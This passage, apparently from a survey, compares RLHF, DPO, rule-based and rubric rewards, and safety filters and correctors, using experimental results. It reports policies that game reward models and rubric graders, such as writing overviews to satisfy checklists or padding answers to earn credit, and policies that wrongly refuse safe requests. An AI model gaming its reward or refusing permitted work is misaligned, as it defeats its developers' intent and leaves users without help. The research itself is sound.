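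Ivison and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues both found the opposite. One likely reason for the difference is the quality of the learned reward model. Sun and colleagues did not study how best to train one, and they conclude that fitting a reward model to the preference data is probably not enough on its own. The data may also have suited DPO unusually well, because every stored answer came from the model that DPO then trained. Ivison and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO did badly on answers unlike those of its starting model. The 70B results are less certain than the 8B ones, because Sun and colleagues ran each method only once at 70B, with its best settings.

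The update rule also had a large effect. With the same true judge and new answers, the 70B model reached 85.7% under RPO but 78.5% under REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a simpler alternative to PPO. That difference is about as large as the gain from new answers, so a comparison between DPO and a single reinforcement learning algorithm may reflect the algorithm more than the reward model.

A small experiment in *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) isolates the reward model in another way, by using a learned reward model without having the policy generate new answers. The method applies the formula for the optimal RLHF policy to a short list of existing answers, with the current policy in place of the reference policy, and trains the policy toward the resulting probabilities.

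Zhang and colleagues compared DDO-RM with DPO on Pythia-410M, using stored pairs of answers from UltraFeedback. On unseen pairs, the DDO-RM policy scored the preferred answer higher 56.0% of the time and the DPO policy 52.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each policy's score for an answer was its average log-probability per token. DDO-RM adjusts this quantity, while DPO adjusts the policy's probability relative to the reference policy's, so the test may favour DDO-RM. The test also did not include any answers generated by either policy. Zhang and colleagues call the result preliminary because it comes from one small model, one dataset and three runs per method, and they say PPO with the same reward model would be a fairer comparison.

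Comparisons also have to start from the same checkpoint. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports DPO runs on HH-RLHF in which the trained policy was evaluated against the original instruction-tuned model. With a Qwen-family model, the policy won 46.9% of decided contests when DPO started from the original model and 82.0% when SFT came first. SFT alone reached 79.0%. Someone who compared the 82.0% with a reinforcement learning run that skipped SFT would credit DPO with an improvement that came mostly from SFT.

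### Two ways to score the same answer

RLHF and DPO both contain a reward function, so researchers can compare those functions without training a policy by reinforcement learning. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of reward models from the same language model, on the same comparisons, with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The models in each pair differed only in how they computed a score.

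As a language model processes text, it computes a hidden representation, a long list of numbers from which it predicts the next token. An explicit reward model, as used in RLHF, combines the numbers in the complete answer's representation into one score using learned weights. An implicit reward model, as in a DPO policy, computes the score from the probability ratio instead.

Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of runs used 2,000 general chat comparisons from UltraFeedback, and another used 1,000 comparisons of maths solutions. Both kinds ranked almost all of their training pairs correctly. The table shows how often each ranked the better answer higher on pairs that were not in its training data.

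| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New maths pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, the implicit models did as well or better. After training on chat, for instance, the implicit models chose the better maths solution on one benchmark 73.7% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the explicit models, which is close to chance. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this as an open question.

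They explain the weakness on new wording by following one training step. Suppose the answers are single tokens, the hidden representations stay fixed, and a comparison teaches the model to prefer "yes" to "no". The explicit model's update then depends only on the hidden representations. "Certainly" probably has a representation closer to that of "yes" than to that of "no", so its reward rises as well. The implicit model's update raises the output score of "yes" and lowers that of "no", but leaves the scores of other tokens, such as "certainly" and "never", unchanged. The probabilities of these other tokens can still shift, because all probabilities must add up to one, but they shift by the same factor, so the update doesn't teach the implicit model whether "certainly" or "never" is better.

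For longer answers, training can move the implicit reward in the wrong direction. The formula for the change in implicit reward compares every token in the new answer with every token in the training answer. Similar contexts push the reward in the right direction when the tokens match, but can push it in the wrong direction when the tokens differ and each would have been likely in the other's place. Training the model to prefer one phrase can thus lower the reward of a synonym.

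Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four phrases of agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four of disagreement, and trained the reward models to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit models were both perfect on the original phrases. On paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models preferred agreement only about 2% of the time. With only eight training phrases, the experiment exaggerates a problem that was much milder on UltraFeedback. But it confirms the predicted direction, and Razin and colleagues trained all of the models' weights, so the effect does not depend on the fixed representations assumed in the theory.

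If the answers in the pharmacy assistant's comparisons always recommend asking "your pharmacist", DPO might barely raise the probability of an equally good answer that says "a chemist", or might lower it. That would matter for coherence. But Razin and colleagues reworded the answers, not the users' requests, and measured how models ranked answers rather than what the models wrote.

They also tested three rival explanations. One is that the task is harder for an implicit reward model because it must learn to produce good answers in order to recognise them. They proved that it can recognise good answers without learning to produce them. Suppose the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a million attempts. A policy that multiplies the probability of every correct answer by ten still almost never produces one, but its implicit reward ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

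An experimental check used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but computer scientists widely believe that finding one is hard. After training on 1,000 networks of ten points, implicit reward models based on Pythia-1B distinguished valid from invalid routes in 99.3% of new cases, compared with 98.0% for explicit ones. The implicit models never produced a valid route when prompted to generate one.

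The other two explanations for the gap concern how the score is computed. An implicit reward uses the hidden representations at every step of an answer, including early steps where the meaning is still incomplete, and subtracts a term for the reference policy. Razin and colleagues trained explicit models on the representations from every step, and implicit models without the reference term, but the gap remained in both cases.

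These results count against part of Swamy and colleagues' account, the claim that separate reward models are more accurate because checking an answer is easier than producing one. Razin and colleagues accept that this difference may still help explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, and dispute only that it explains why explicit reward models rank answers more accurately. The Hamiltonian test is one artificial task, but it is a direct counterexample because these models could not produce a valid route, yet the implicit reward model was just as accurate as the explicit one.

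### Over-optimisation in both families

As training went on in Sun and colleagues' experiment, the learned reward model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had described this failure in 2022, also using a large reward model in place of human labellers. They trained policies against smaller reward models that had learned from the large model's judgements, and found that the large model's scores first rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point.

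DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model. In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in DPO and related methods. The policy still fits a reward function to limited data, and it can move toward answers that this function scores too highly. One remedy, proposed in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), is to reweight the training examples.

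Whether a policy counts as over-optimised can depend on the test. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO for longer, scores kept improving on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, but fell on school maths and on a test of following precise instructions.

A separate reward model gives the team another component it can fix. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model before PPO begins, so that it errs toward low scores and gives the policy less to exploit. The policy, trained with no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, matched or beat several standard RLHF methods on film reviews and summaries. The experiments used relatively small models and two narrow tasks.

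### Testing the reward model first

An engineer can check a separate reward model for faults before running any reinforcement learning. For the pharmacy assistant, the engineer could write several versions of the full warning and several false reassurances, and check that every warning scores higher than every reassurance. If one doesn't, the engineer can correct the comparisons or retrain the reward model. In DPO, the implicit reward is defined by the policy, so the same check has to wait until the policy has been trained.

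Public benchmarks do this on a larger scale. RewardBench contains pairs of answers from many sources, with one answer in each pair marked as better, and measures how often a reward model scores that answer higher. Best-of-N sampling is closer to how a reward model is actually used. Ivison and colleagues had the SFT model write 16 answers to each prompt and the reward model pick one, then scored the chosen answers on ordinary benchmarks. They applied both tests to four reward models and then trained a policy with each. The mixed data in the table combined UltraFeedback with several other datasets.

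| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | Policy's maths score | Policy's overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average score. The reward model that produced the best policy ranked first on best-of-16, but the one that produced the second-best policy ranked last. Four reward models are too few to estimate how well either test predicts policy performance in general, and the policies differ by only 1.2 points. But the results do show that a gain of almost 19 points on RewardBench need not improve the policy.

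One reason may be that such benchmarks count only which answer scores higher. Razin and colleagues point to earlier proofs that reinforcement learning also needs the scores to be far enough apart. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, the policy has little to learn from, even when the order is correct. In their experiments, explicit reward models gave more widely separated scores than implicit ones, including on the maths and code pairs that the implicit models ranked more accurately. Another likely reason is that benchmark pairs are fixed, whereas a policy in training produces new kinds of answers, and the reward model mistakenly gives some of them high scores.

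A separate reward model also lets developers train on prompts that nobody has labelled. Ivison and colleagues raised the policy's score on the school maths test from 46% to 62% by using prompts from the test's training set and a 70B reward model. Their smaller reward model, trained only on UltraFeedback, did worse on these prompts than on UltraFeedback prompts, so the method depends on a reward model that works on the new prompts.

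When a Llama 3 policy with 8 billion parameters was trained with a 70B reward model, replacing the UltraFeedback prompts with a mixture that included more maths and code lowered its reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6 and its coding score from 55.0 to 48.2. Only the prompts changed and the reward model stayed the same, but PPO still adjusted the entire policy. On the older Tülu 2 model, the same substitution had changed the overall average by less than half a point.

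### From average scores to a single bad answer

Experiments like these can show which dataset caused a fault. Before preference training, Tülu 2 scored 91.8 for safety. Training on the 2023 Chatbot Arena comparisons lowered that score sharply under both methods, while the other four datasets left it almost unchanged. Since only the data had changed, Ivison and colleagues could attribute the drop to the voters, who seem to have preferred more toxic answers. The score fell less under PPO, but it still fell because the reward model had been trained on the same votes.

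A developer investigating one bad answer has less evidence, because a benchmark average combines hundreds of answers and can stay the same while the policy's advice about ibuprofen gets worse. With a separate reward model, the developer can also score the bad answer against a good one. If the bad answer scores higher, the fault probably lies in the comparisons or in what the reward model learned from them. If the good answer scores higher, the developer should look at the policy's training, perhaps at whether the prompts included anything similar. None of these studies planted a known fault and counted how often such a check found it, so their results do not establish how much a separate reward model improves diagnosis.

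## Experiments that split the reward into parts

When a reward model scores a bad answer above a good one, developers cannot tell from the two scores whether length, tone or content made the difference. They can get a more specific signal by scoring each quality separately and combining the scores during training. Like classic RLHF, these designs divide only the training signal and still produce a single policy.

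### Rule-based rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) split up the safety part of the reward because labellers were filling gaps in their instructions with their own preferences. Some favoured replies to self-harm requests that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. The team replaced most of this labelling with written rules and a language model that checks whether replies follow them.

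The researchers started from two written policies, in the everyday sense of the word. The content policy covers four areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm) and separates unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them, such as a request to classify a hateful text. The behaviour policy assigns a response type to each category of request. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, used for self-harm, acknowledges the user's feelings and declines to describe methods. For safe requests, the model should comply.

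The team broke these behaviours into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model acting as a grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Researchers labelled 518 answers and adjusted the grader's instructions by hand until it agreed with their labels. The largest grader was right 93.6% of the time on average, but only 82.9% of the time on whether an answer fully complied with the request.

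Rules turn the propositions into rankings. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, a clean refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above an answer with disallowed content. The reward is a weighted sum added to the score of an ordinary reward model, which the team had trained only on comparisons of helpfulness:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is a probability from the grader, either for one proposition or for a class of answers such as "ideal". Their number ranges from 18 to 23, depending on the response type. To fit the weights, the team generated four answers to each prompt with a known ranking, for example one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the disallowed content. For each pair, the loss is max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)), which is zero when the better answer's total reward is at least one point higher. Because there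 are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type are enough. PPO then trains the policy on R_total.

The weights must make the total reward rank answers correctly, so they depend on the helpfulness model's scores. Developers who replace that model should fit the weights again, but they can keep the same rules. When Mu and colleagues added the rules to a reward model that encouraged too many refusals, the share of safe requests that the resulting policy wrongly refused fell by 16 percentage points.

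### Results for safety and over-refusal

The team compared three policies. The first learned from helpfulness data alone. For the second, experienced labellers rated four answers to each safety prompt from 1 to 7, and the team trained a single reward model on these ratings and the helpfulness data. The third used the rules. Researchers on the team judged answers to 353 prompts without knowing which policy had produced them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

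| Training signal | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The policy trained on rules had the best balance, but the one trained on human ratings was the safest. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, rated 98.8% of the latter's answers to 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations as safe, compared with 95.2% for the policy trained on rules and 85.7% for the one trained on helpfulness alone. All three policies scored similarly on four tests of general ability.

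These results do not isolate the effect of splitting the reward, because the rule-based run also replaced human raters with a model and used synthetic example answers in SFT. Without those examples, the policy refused more safe requests.

An early failure gives more direct evidence about diagnosis. The first policy trained on human ratings refused every safe request in the test set. The team found that only a third of the safe prompts in the comparison data included a refusal marked as a bad answer. So the reward model had learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, even though safety data made up only 1% of its training data. The team added refusals to the data and trained a new reward model. The team traced this fault without a split reward, but only after a full PPO run. With rules, a developer can read the grader's output for "refuses" and the weight on that output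 before PPO begins.

### What changing one weight does

Suppose the pharmacy assistant's reward adds two propositions to a helpfulness score, "refers the user to a pharmacist" and "warns about the interaction", each with an initial weight of 1. The developer wants more referrals, so they raise the referral weight to 2.

| Request and answer | Helpfulness | Referral | Warning | Total, referral weight 1 | Total, referral weight 2 |
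|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen: short warning and referral | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Ibuprofen: dosage advice with a warning | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Opening hours: the hours only | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Opening hours: the hours and a referral | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The change reverses the ranking of the two ibuprofen answers, as the developer intended. The ranking flips at a weight of 1.375, where both answers score about 3.14. The gap between the two scores shifts by 0.8, so the developer can also predict that, with a penalty weight of 1, the optimal policy's odds of giving the referral answer would be multiplied by e^0.8, or about 2.2.

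The same change makes the assistant recommend a pharmacist to people who asked when the shop opens. Mu and colleagues reduce this risk by fitting separate weights for each response type, but training on one type can still affect answers to another.

### Three designs from 2023

Developers were already combining separate scores in 2023. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of which answer was more helpful and a cost model on judgements of which was more harmful. They then trained the policy to maximise the reward minus λ times the cost. During training, λ rose while the average cost was above a chosen limit and fell while it was below, so they didn't have to set the weight by hand. Over three rounds starting from Alpaca-7B, a model that is now obsolete, the share of harmful answers fell from about 53% to 2.5%, and ratings of helpfulness rose.

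Meta's team trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because it was hard for a single model to score both well. Each model was the most accurate at scoring the quality it was trained for. The team switched between the scores rather than adding them. It used the safety score for risky requests and for any answer that looked unsafe, and the helpfulness score for everything else.

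Fine-grained RLHF also gave separate scores to different parts of an answer. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, describes it as giving feedback on segments of an answer for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. The method's developers scored relevance within sentences, factual accuracy by sentence, and completeness once for the whole answer. On questions that needed long answers, their policy did better than one trained on a single preference score. Raising the weight on relevance made answers shorter and less complete.

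### Rubrics and checklists

More recent methods use a new set of criteria for each request. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a strong language model turn a reference answer into a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the policy's answers. They trained the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same request and rewards each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average.

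In the baselines, the same judge gave a single overall score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues tested the policies on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which has grading criteria written by doctors.

| What the judge or rubric writer had | One overall score | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% | 35.9% |

The rubric helped in both rows, although part of the gain may come from the knowledge of the stronger model that wrote it. HealthBench also grades by rubric, which may favour a policy trained on rubrics. But in a separate experiment, rubric training raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% relative to the single-score baseline.

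The rubric results in the table come from a version with no adjustable weights, in which the judge read all the criteria and then gave a single score. In another version, the judge ruled on each criterion separately and a program added up the points, with 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. Gunjal and colleagues found that this weighted sum gave more control but "can be brittle". The single score did better overall, so splitting the reward into criteria helped most when they served as instructions to the judge.

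Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, tested a similar idea with DPO. They sampled answers of varying quality to each request and used a 72-billion-parameter model to list the ways an answer could fail and weight each one. The same model then scored pairs of answers on each item, with small programs helping on items that code could check. DPO treated the answer with the higher weighted average as preferred. The table compares this method with two single-score baselines, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

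| Source of the preferences | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| The same 72B judge, one overall score | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork, a trained reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

FollowBench and InFoBench test whether answers meet explicit requirements, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure win rates against GPT-4 in general use. The comparison with the same judge is the most informative because the checklist is the main difference. The checklist did better on all four tests, and without the programs it still scored 73.8 on FollowBench. Skywork did much better than the checklist on AlpacaEval, so a trained reward model seems to measure something in general conversation that the checklists did not.

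A list of criteria can also leave out things that matter. In early runs by Viswanathan and colleagues, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, because an overview could satisfy the checklist. They added to each checklist an item requiring a direct, relevant response in a suitable tone.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this problem on medical and science questions. They separated grading errors, where the grader credits an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet, from rubric gaps, where the rubric omits something important. To detect grading errors, every 25 training steps they took the criteria that the grader had newly credited and measured the share that three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak grader on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training.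 With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The strong grader did not fix the omissions. Three frontier models preferred the trained medical policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. An answer could earn points for each fact and disclaimer it contained even if it was no longer coherent as a reply.

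Because the reward has separate criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues could find where the scoring went wrong. They sorted 53,447 grading errors by type, and the most common was a criterion with two requirements of which the answer met only one. A developer can rewrite such a criterion. The researchers could not show that the imbalance in the weights caused the decline in quality, because they did not retrain with different weights. They also ran each configuration only once. Rubric training does not always lengthen answers. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the number of test answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, while the average length fell by a third.

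### Whether behaviour follows the weight

Developers can set a weight exactly, but that alone does not give them component-level control. In a simple test, Mu and colleagues replaced their fitted weights with hand-set ones, ranging from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for disallowed content. They then multiplied these weights by ten to make the rules count for more relative to helpfulness. The table gives results for a medium-sized policy. Its first two columns follow the team's discussion of these runs, because those headings appear to be reversed in the paper's data table.

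| Weights | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Hand-set | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

Multiplying the weights made the policy safer, but it also increased wrongful refusals and changed the style of refusals. The style of the policy's soft refusals was poor under the default settings, and the team improved it by training on more prompts that called for soft refusals. This did not harm the other safety measures, so in this case changing the data controlled the policy's behavior with fewer side effects than changing the overall strength of the rules.

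Changing a reward's weight can also have almost no effect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. On AIME, a maths competition, the share of answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it rose clearly only when the weight was 0.25. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, and in their runs the policy learned to satisfy the length reward first, whatever its weight.

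GRPO can also hide weights through its normalisation. It adds up an answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only in the length term, and the division cancels the length weight. The division also erases differences in the number of checks passed. In a group of two answers where one fails both checks, the other scores 0.71 whether it passes one check or both. GDPO, proposed by Liu and colleagues, normalises each reward before adding them, so passing both checks scores 1.41. It improved results on most tests but did not make the length weight reliable, so the normalisation cannot be the whole explanation.

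Liu and colleagues got better control by giving the length reward only to correct answers. With this change, lowering the length weight steadily increased the number of long answers. With GDPO and equal weights, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

They also added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, when training a policy to write correct, short programs. With GDPO, errors fell on all four coding benchmarks, from 13.2% to 2.5% on one. The share of tests passed also fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. These rewards come from automated checks rather than human preferences, but the same interactions can arise wherever one network is trained on several scores.

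Removing a reward can also expose such interactions. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) used five rewards to train a 4-billion-parameter model to use software tools, then retrained it with each reward set to zero in turn. Without the reward for passing correct arguments to the tools, the model's score fell by 4.2 points on one benchmark but rose on another because the model called tools more aggressively.

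### Tuning the weights together

Developers can reply that they should choose all the weights together and judge the combination by the policy it produces. Mu and colleagues' fitted weights support this, since they balanced safety and helpfulness better than either hand-set version. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a similar fix in a system that suggests further edits to an image. Training on users' clicks raised a measure of repetition among the suggestions from 17.2 to 28.1. Adding a reward for diversity lowered it to 19.1. Rescaling the rewards and adjusting their weights during training then lowered it to 11.9, and finally adding a reward for suggestions that matched the image lowered it to 8.8.

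The way rewards are combined often matters more than their exact weights. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a model that learned to judge long answers with the help of tools and earned a reward for its choice of tool only when its judgement was correct. Doubling the weight on tool choice made no significant difference, but when the developers removed the link between the two rewards, the model learned to collect the tool reward while judging badly. In *Trust Your Memory* (2026), a smart-home assistant's scores were multiplied so that a failure on one could cancel out the others, and replacing the product with a plain sum lowered accuracy by 4.62%. Linking rewards with a fixed strength is not always enough. In the runs described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a reward that depended on correctness did better than a plain sum, but a version in which the strength of that dependence was constant did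 worst of the four alternatives.

Joint tuning can therefore produce a better policy, but developers cannot treat the rewards as independent, because adjusting the weight of one may spoil a good combination. In *Sotopia-RL* (2025), which trained models for social conversations, every change to the relative weights of the rewards made performance worse, as did adding a reward for believability.

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) infer an answer's quality from its pattern of passes and failures, instead of fixing the points for each criterion in advance. They use a statistical model from exam design, in which some questions separate strong candidates from weak ones better than others do. A criterion that every current answer meets does little to identify the best one, however important it is. The method scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO on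 average across four sets of medical, science and general rubrics. However, the developer can no longer directly decide how many points a warning about ibuprofen is worth.

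## Experiments that add a filter or a corrector

The methods described so far all change the weights of the model that answers the user. Developers can instead leave those weights unchanged and divide the deployed system by adding a filter or a corrector, like those in the pharmacy chain.

### A safety layer or "baked-in" safety

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) is an early direct comparison of the two approaches and predates InstructGPT. The team started from BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it to imitate human conversations, mostly from Reddit, without using preference comparisons. It had learned offensive language from those conversations, and the team tried two ways of dealing with this.

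In the two-stage system, a separate classifier labelled both the user's message and the chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. If it labelled either unsafe, the system replaced the reply with a suggestion to talk about one of 1,087 harmless topics, chosen at random.

For the baked-in version, the team used the classifier only during training. When it flagged a training example, they replaced the reply the chatbot was meant to imitate with a change of subject. They then fine-tuned the chatbot on a mixture of altered and ordinary examples. They thought deleting the flagged examples would be worse, because a chatbot that has never been trained on abuse has not learned how to answer it and may copy it back.

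Xu and colleagues saw advantages in both designs. Improving a separate classifier improves the whole system without further work on the chatbot. But the extra model needs more computation and makes the system harder to share, and anyone who downloads the system can remove the classifier. They argued that, in the long run, a single model should be able to detect when its next response would be unsafe.

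The systems were tested on 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive, and three people judged each reply. In a separate test, people read pairs of friendlier conversations and chose which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time. The semi-supervised classifier in the table was also trained on conversations labelled by another classifier.

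| System | Replies judged safe | Chosen over plain BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 55.0% | – |
| Baked in, standard classifier | 75.6% | 46% |
| Baked in, semi-supervised classifier | 78.3% | 49% |
| Separate, standard classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| Separate, semi-supervised classifier | 83.9% | 51% |
| Separate, classifier trained on provocative conversations | 94.4% | 47% |

The team tried two classifiers both as a separate filter and baked into the model. The filter was safer each time, by 21 replies out of 180 with the standard classifier and by 10 with the other. One likely reason is that a filter can check a reply after the chatbot has written it, whereas the baked-in model has to learn from examples when to change the subject. The team never baked in the classifier behind the 94.4% in the last row, so that figure has no matched comparison. That classifier's training data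 also closely resembled the test.

None of the preferences in the table differs significantly from an even split, so changing the subject did not clearly make conversation worse, although the test could have missed a small effect. The chatbot also rarely changed the subject in friendly chat, doing so in 2.6% of replies with the standard filter and 0.3% with the one trained on provocative conversations. Two other designs clearly did worse. When the team trained the chatbot to give a single bland apology instead of changing the subject, people chose it only 40% of the time. With a filter that blocked sensitive topics, including politics and medical advice, they chose it 37% of the time. That filter interrupted 8.0% of replies in friendly chat, which may be why people disliked it. But a combination of the topic and safety filters interrupted just as many replies and scored 50%, which the team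 could not explain.

Giving the altered examples more weight in fine-tuning made the baked-in chatbot more cautious. Tripling the weight cut the share of unsafe replies to Reddit threads, as judged by an older classifier, from 3.3% to 0.9%, but raised the share of replies that changed the subject from 29% to 66%. In friendly conversations, the chatbot changed the subject in 0.2% of replies or less. The weight therefore works much like a filter's threshold, except that changing it requires retraining the chatbot.

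### Teaching a model when not to be cautious

A follow-up study, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), looked more closely at this excess of safe replies. The team had put BlenderBot 3 on a public website and collected conversations and ratings from its users. They trained a reward model on ratings and existing safety data, then used it to train a 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot. This raised the share of replies that the reward model rated as good from 83.3% to 90.4%. In the most hostile conversations, however, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The team suggested that safety had too little influence on the reward model's ratings because the model covered too many other qualities.

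They next built safety into the model by replacing unsafe replies with a canned message that called the subject sensitive and offered to talk about something else.

| Training | Replies rated good | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| With one fixed safe message | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| With safe messages that name the topic | 87.7% | 99.4% |
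| With topic messages and examples of when not to use them | 90.4% | 99.6% |

With the fixed message, the chatbot became safe but also gave the message in harmless conversations. Varying the message to mention what the user had been talking about fixed most of the problem. To fix the rest, the team paired harmless conversations with the canned message and trained the chatbot to be less likely to give that reply. Mu and colleagues later used much the same remedy for their policy that refused every safe request.

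The team also tried training the chatbot only to avoid known unsafe replies. Safety in the most hostile conversations reached just 64.8%, and the replies were often incoherent. The training discouraged particular replies but didn't teach the chatbot what to say instead.

The safety scores near 100% are probably too high, because the same classifier selected the unsafe training examples and scored the new replies. Any kind of offence it missed would be left out of the training examples and counted as safe in the test. Xu and colleagues still ran a separate filter on the deployed chatbot.

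They also retrained that filter on its own, using conversations from the website. On this new data, its F1 for unsafe messages rose from 51.4 to 98.4. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of unsafe messages the filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The old filter was bound to score low because it had already let through the unsafe replies in those conversations. The score changed by less than half a point on three older test sets, but retraining had the side effect of lowering it from 86.2 to 78.7 on a fourth, made of messages that people had written to fool a classifier.

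### A small model that rewrites answers

When a filter blocks a reply, it also discards whatever was useful in it. If the pharmacy assistant drafts a clear answer that leaves out the kidney warning, a corrector could add the warning and keep the rest.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained a small language model to do this. They collected answers to about 27,000 questions from several open models. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators then revised the answers according to written principles and left the good ones unchanged. The corrector, μ, takes a question x and an original answer y_o, and training minimises its loss on the corrected answer y_c:

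−log μ(y_c | x, y_o)

This is ordinary SFT with the draft added to the input. Before this stage, the team trained the corrector to copy answers unchanged, so that it would start from the draft and edit it. Because the corrector needs only text, it also works on models whose weights are private.

Ji and colleagues trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and used each one, without further training, on the same 11 models, ranging from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced all 11. On two sets of safety questions, the 7-billion-parameter corrector improved helpfulness by an average of 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%. The 68.9% gain in helpfulness reported in the paper's abstract matches the average gain on two other tests, one of empathy and one of reasoning about dialogues.

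The corrector's effect varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. On one of the safety sets, it made Alpaca-7B 70.7% more harmless and 38.2% more helpful. Llama 2 70B Chat, which had already been trained with RLHF, became only 4.1% more harmless but 6.6% less helpful. A developer can attach the same corrector to any model, but still has to measure its effect on each one.

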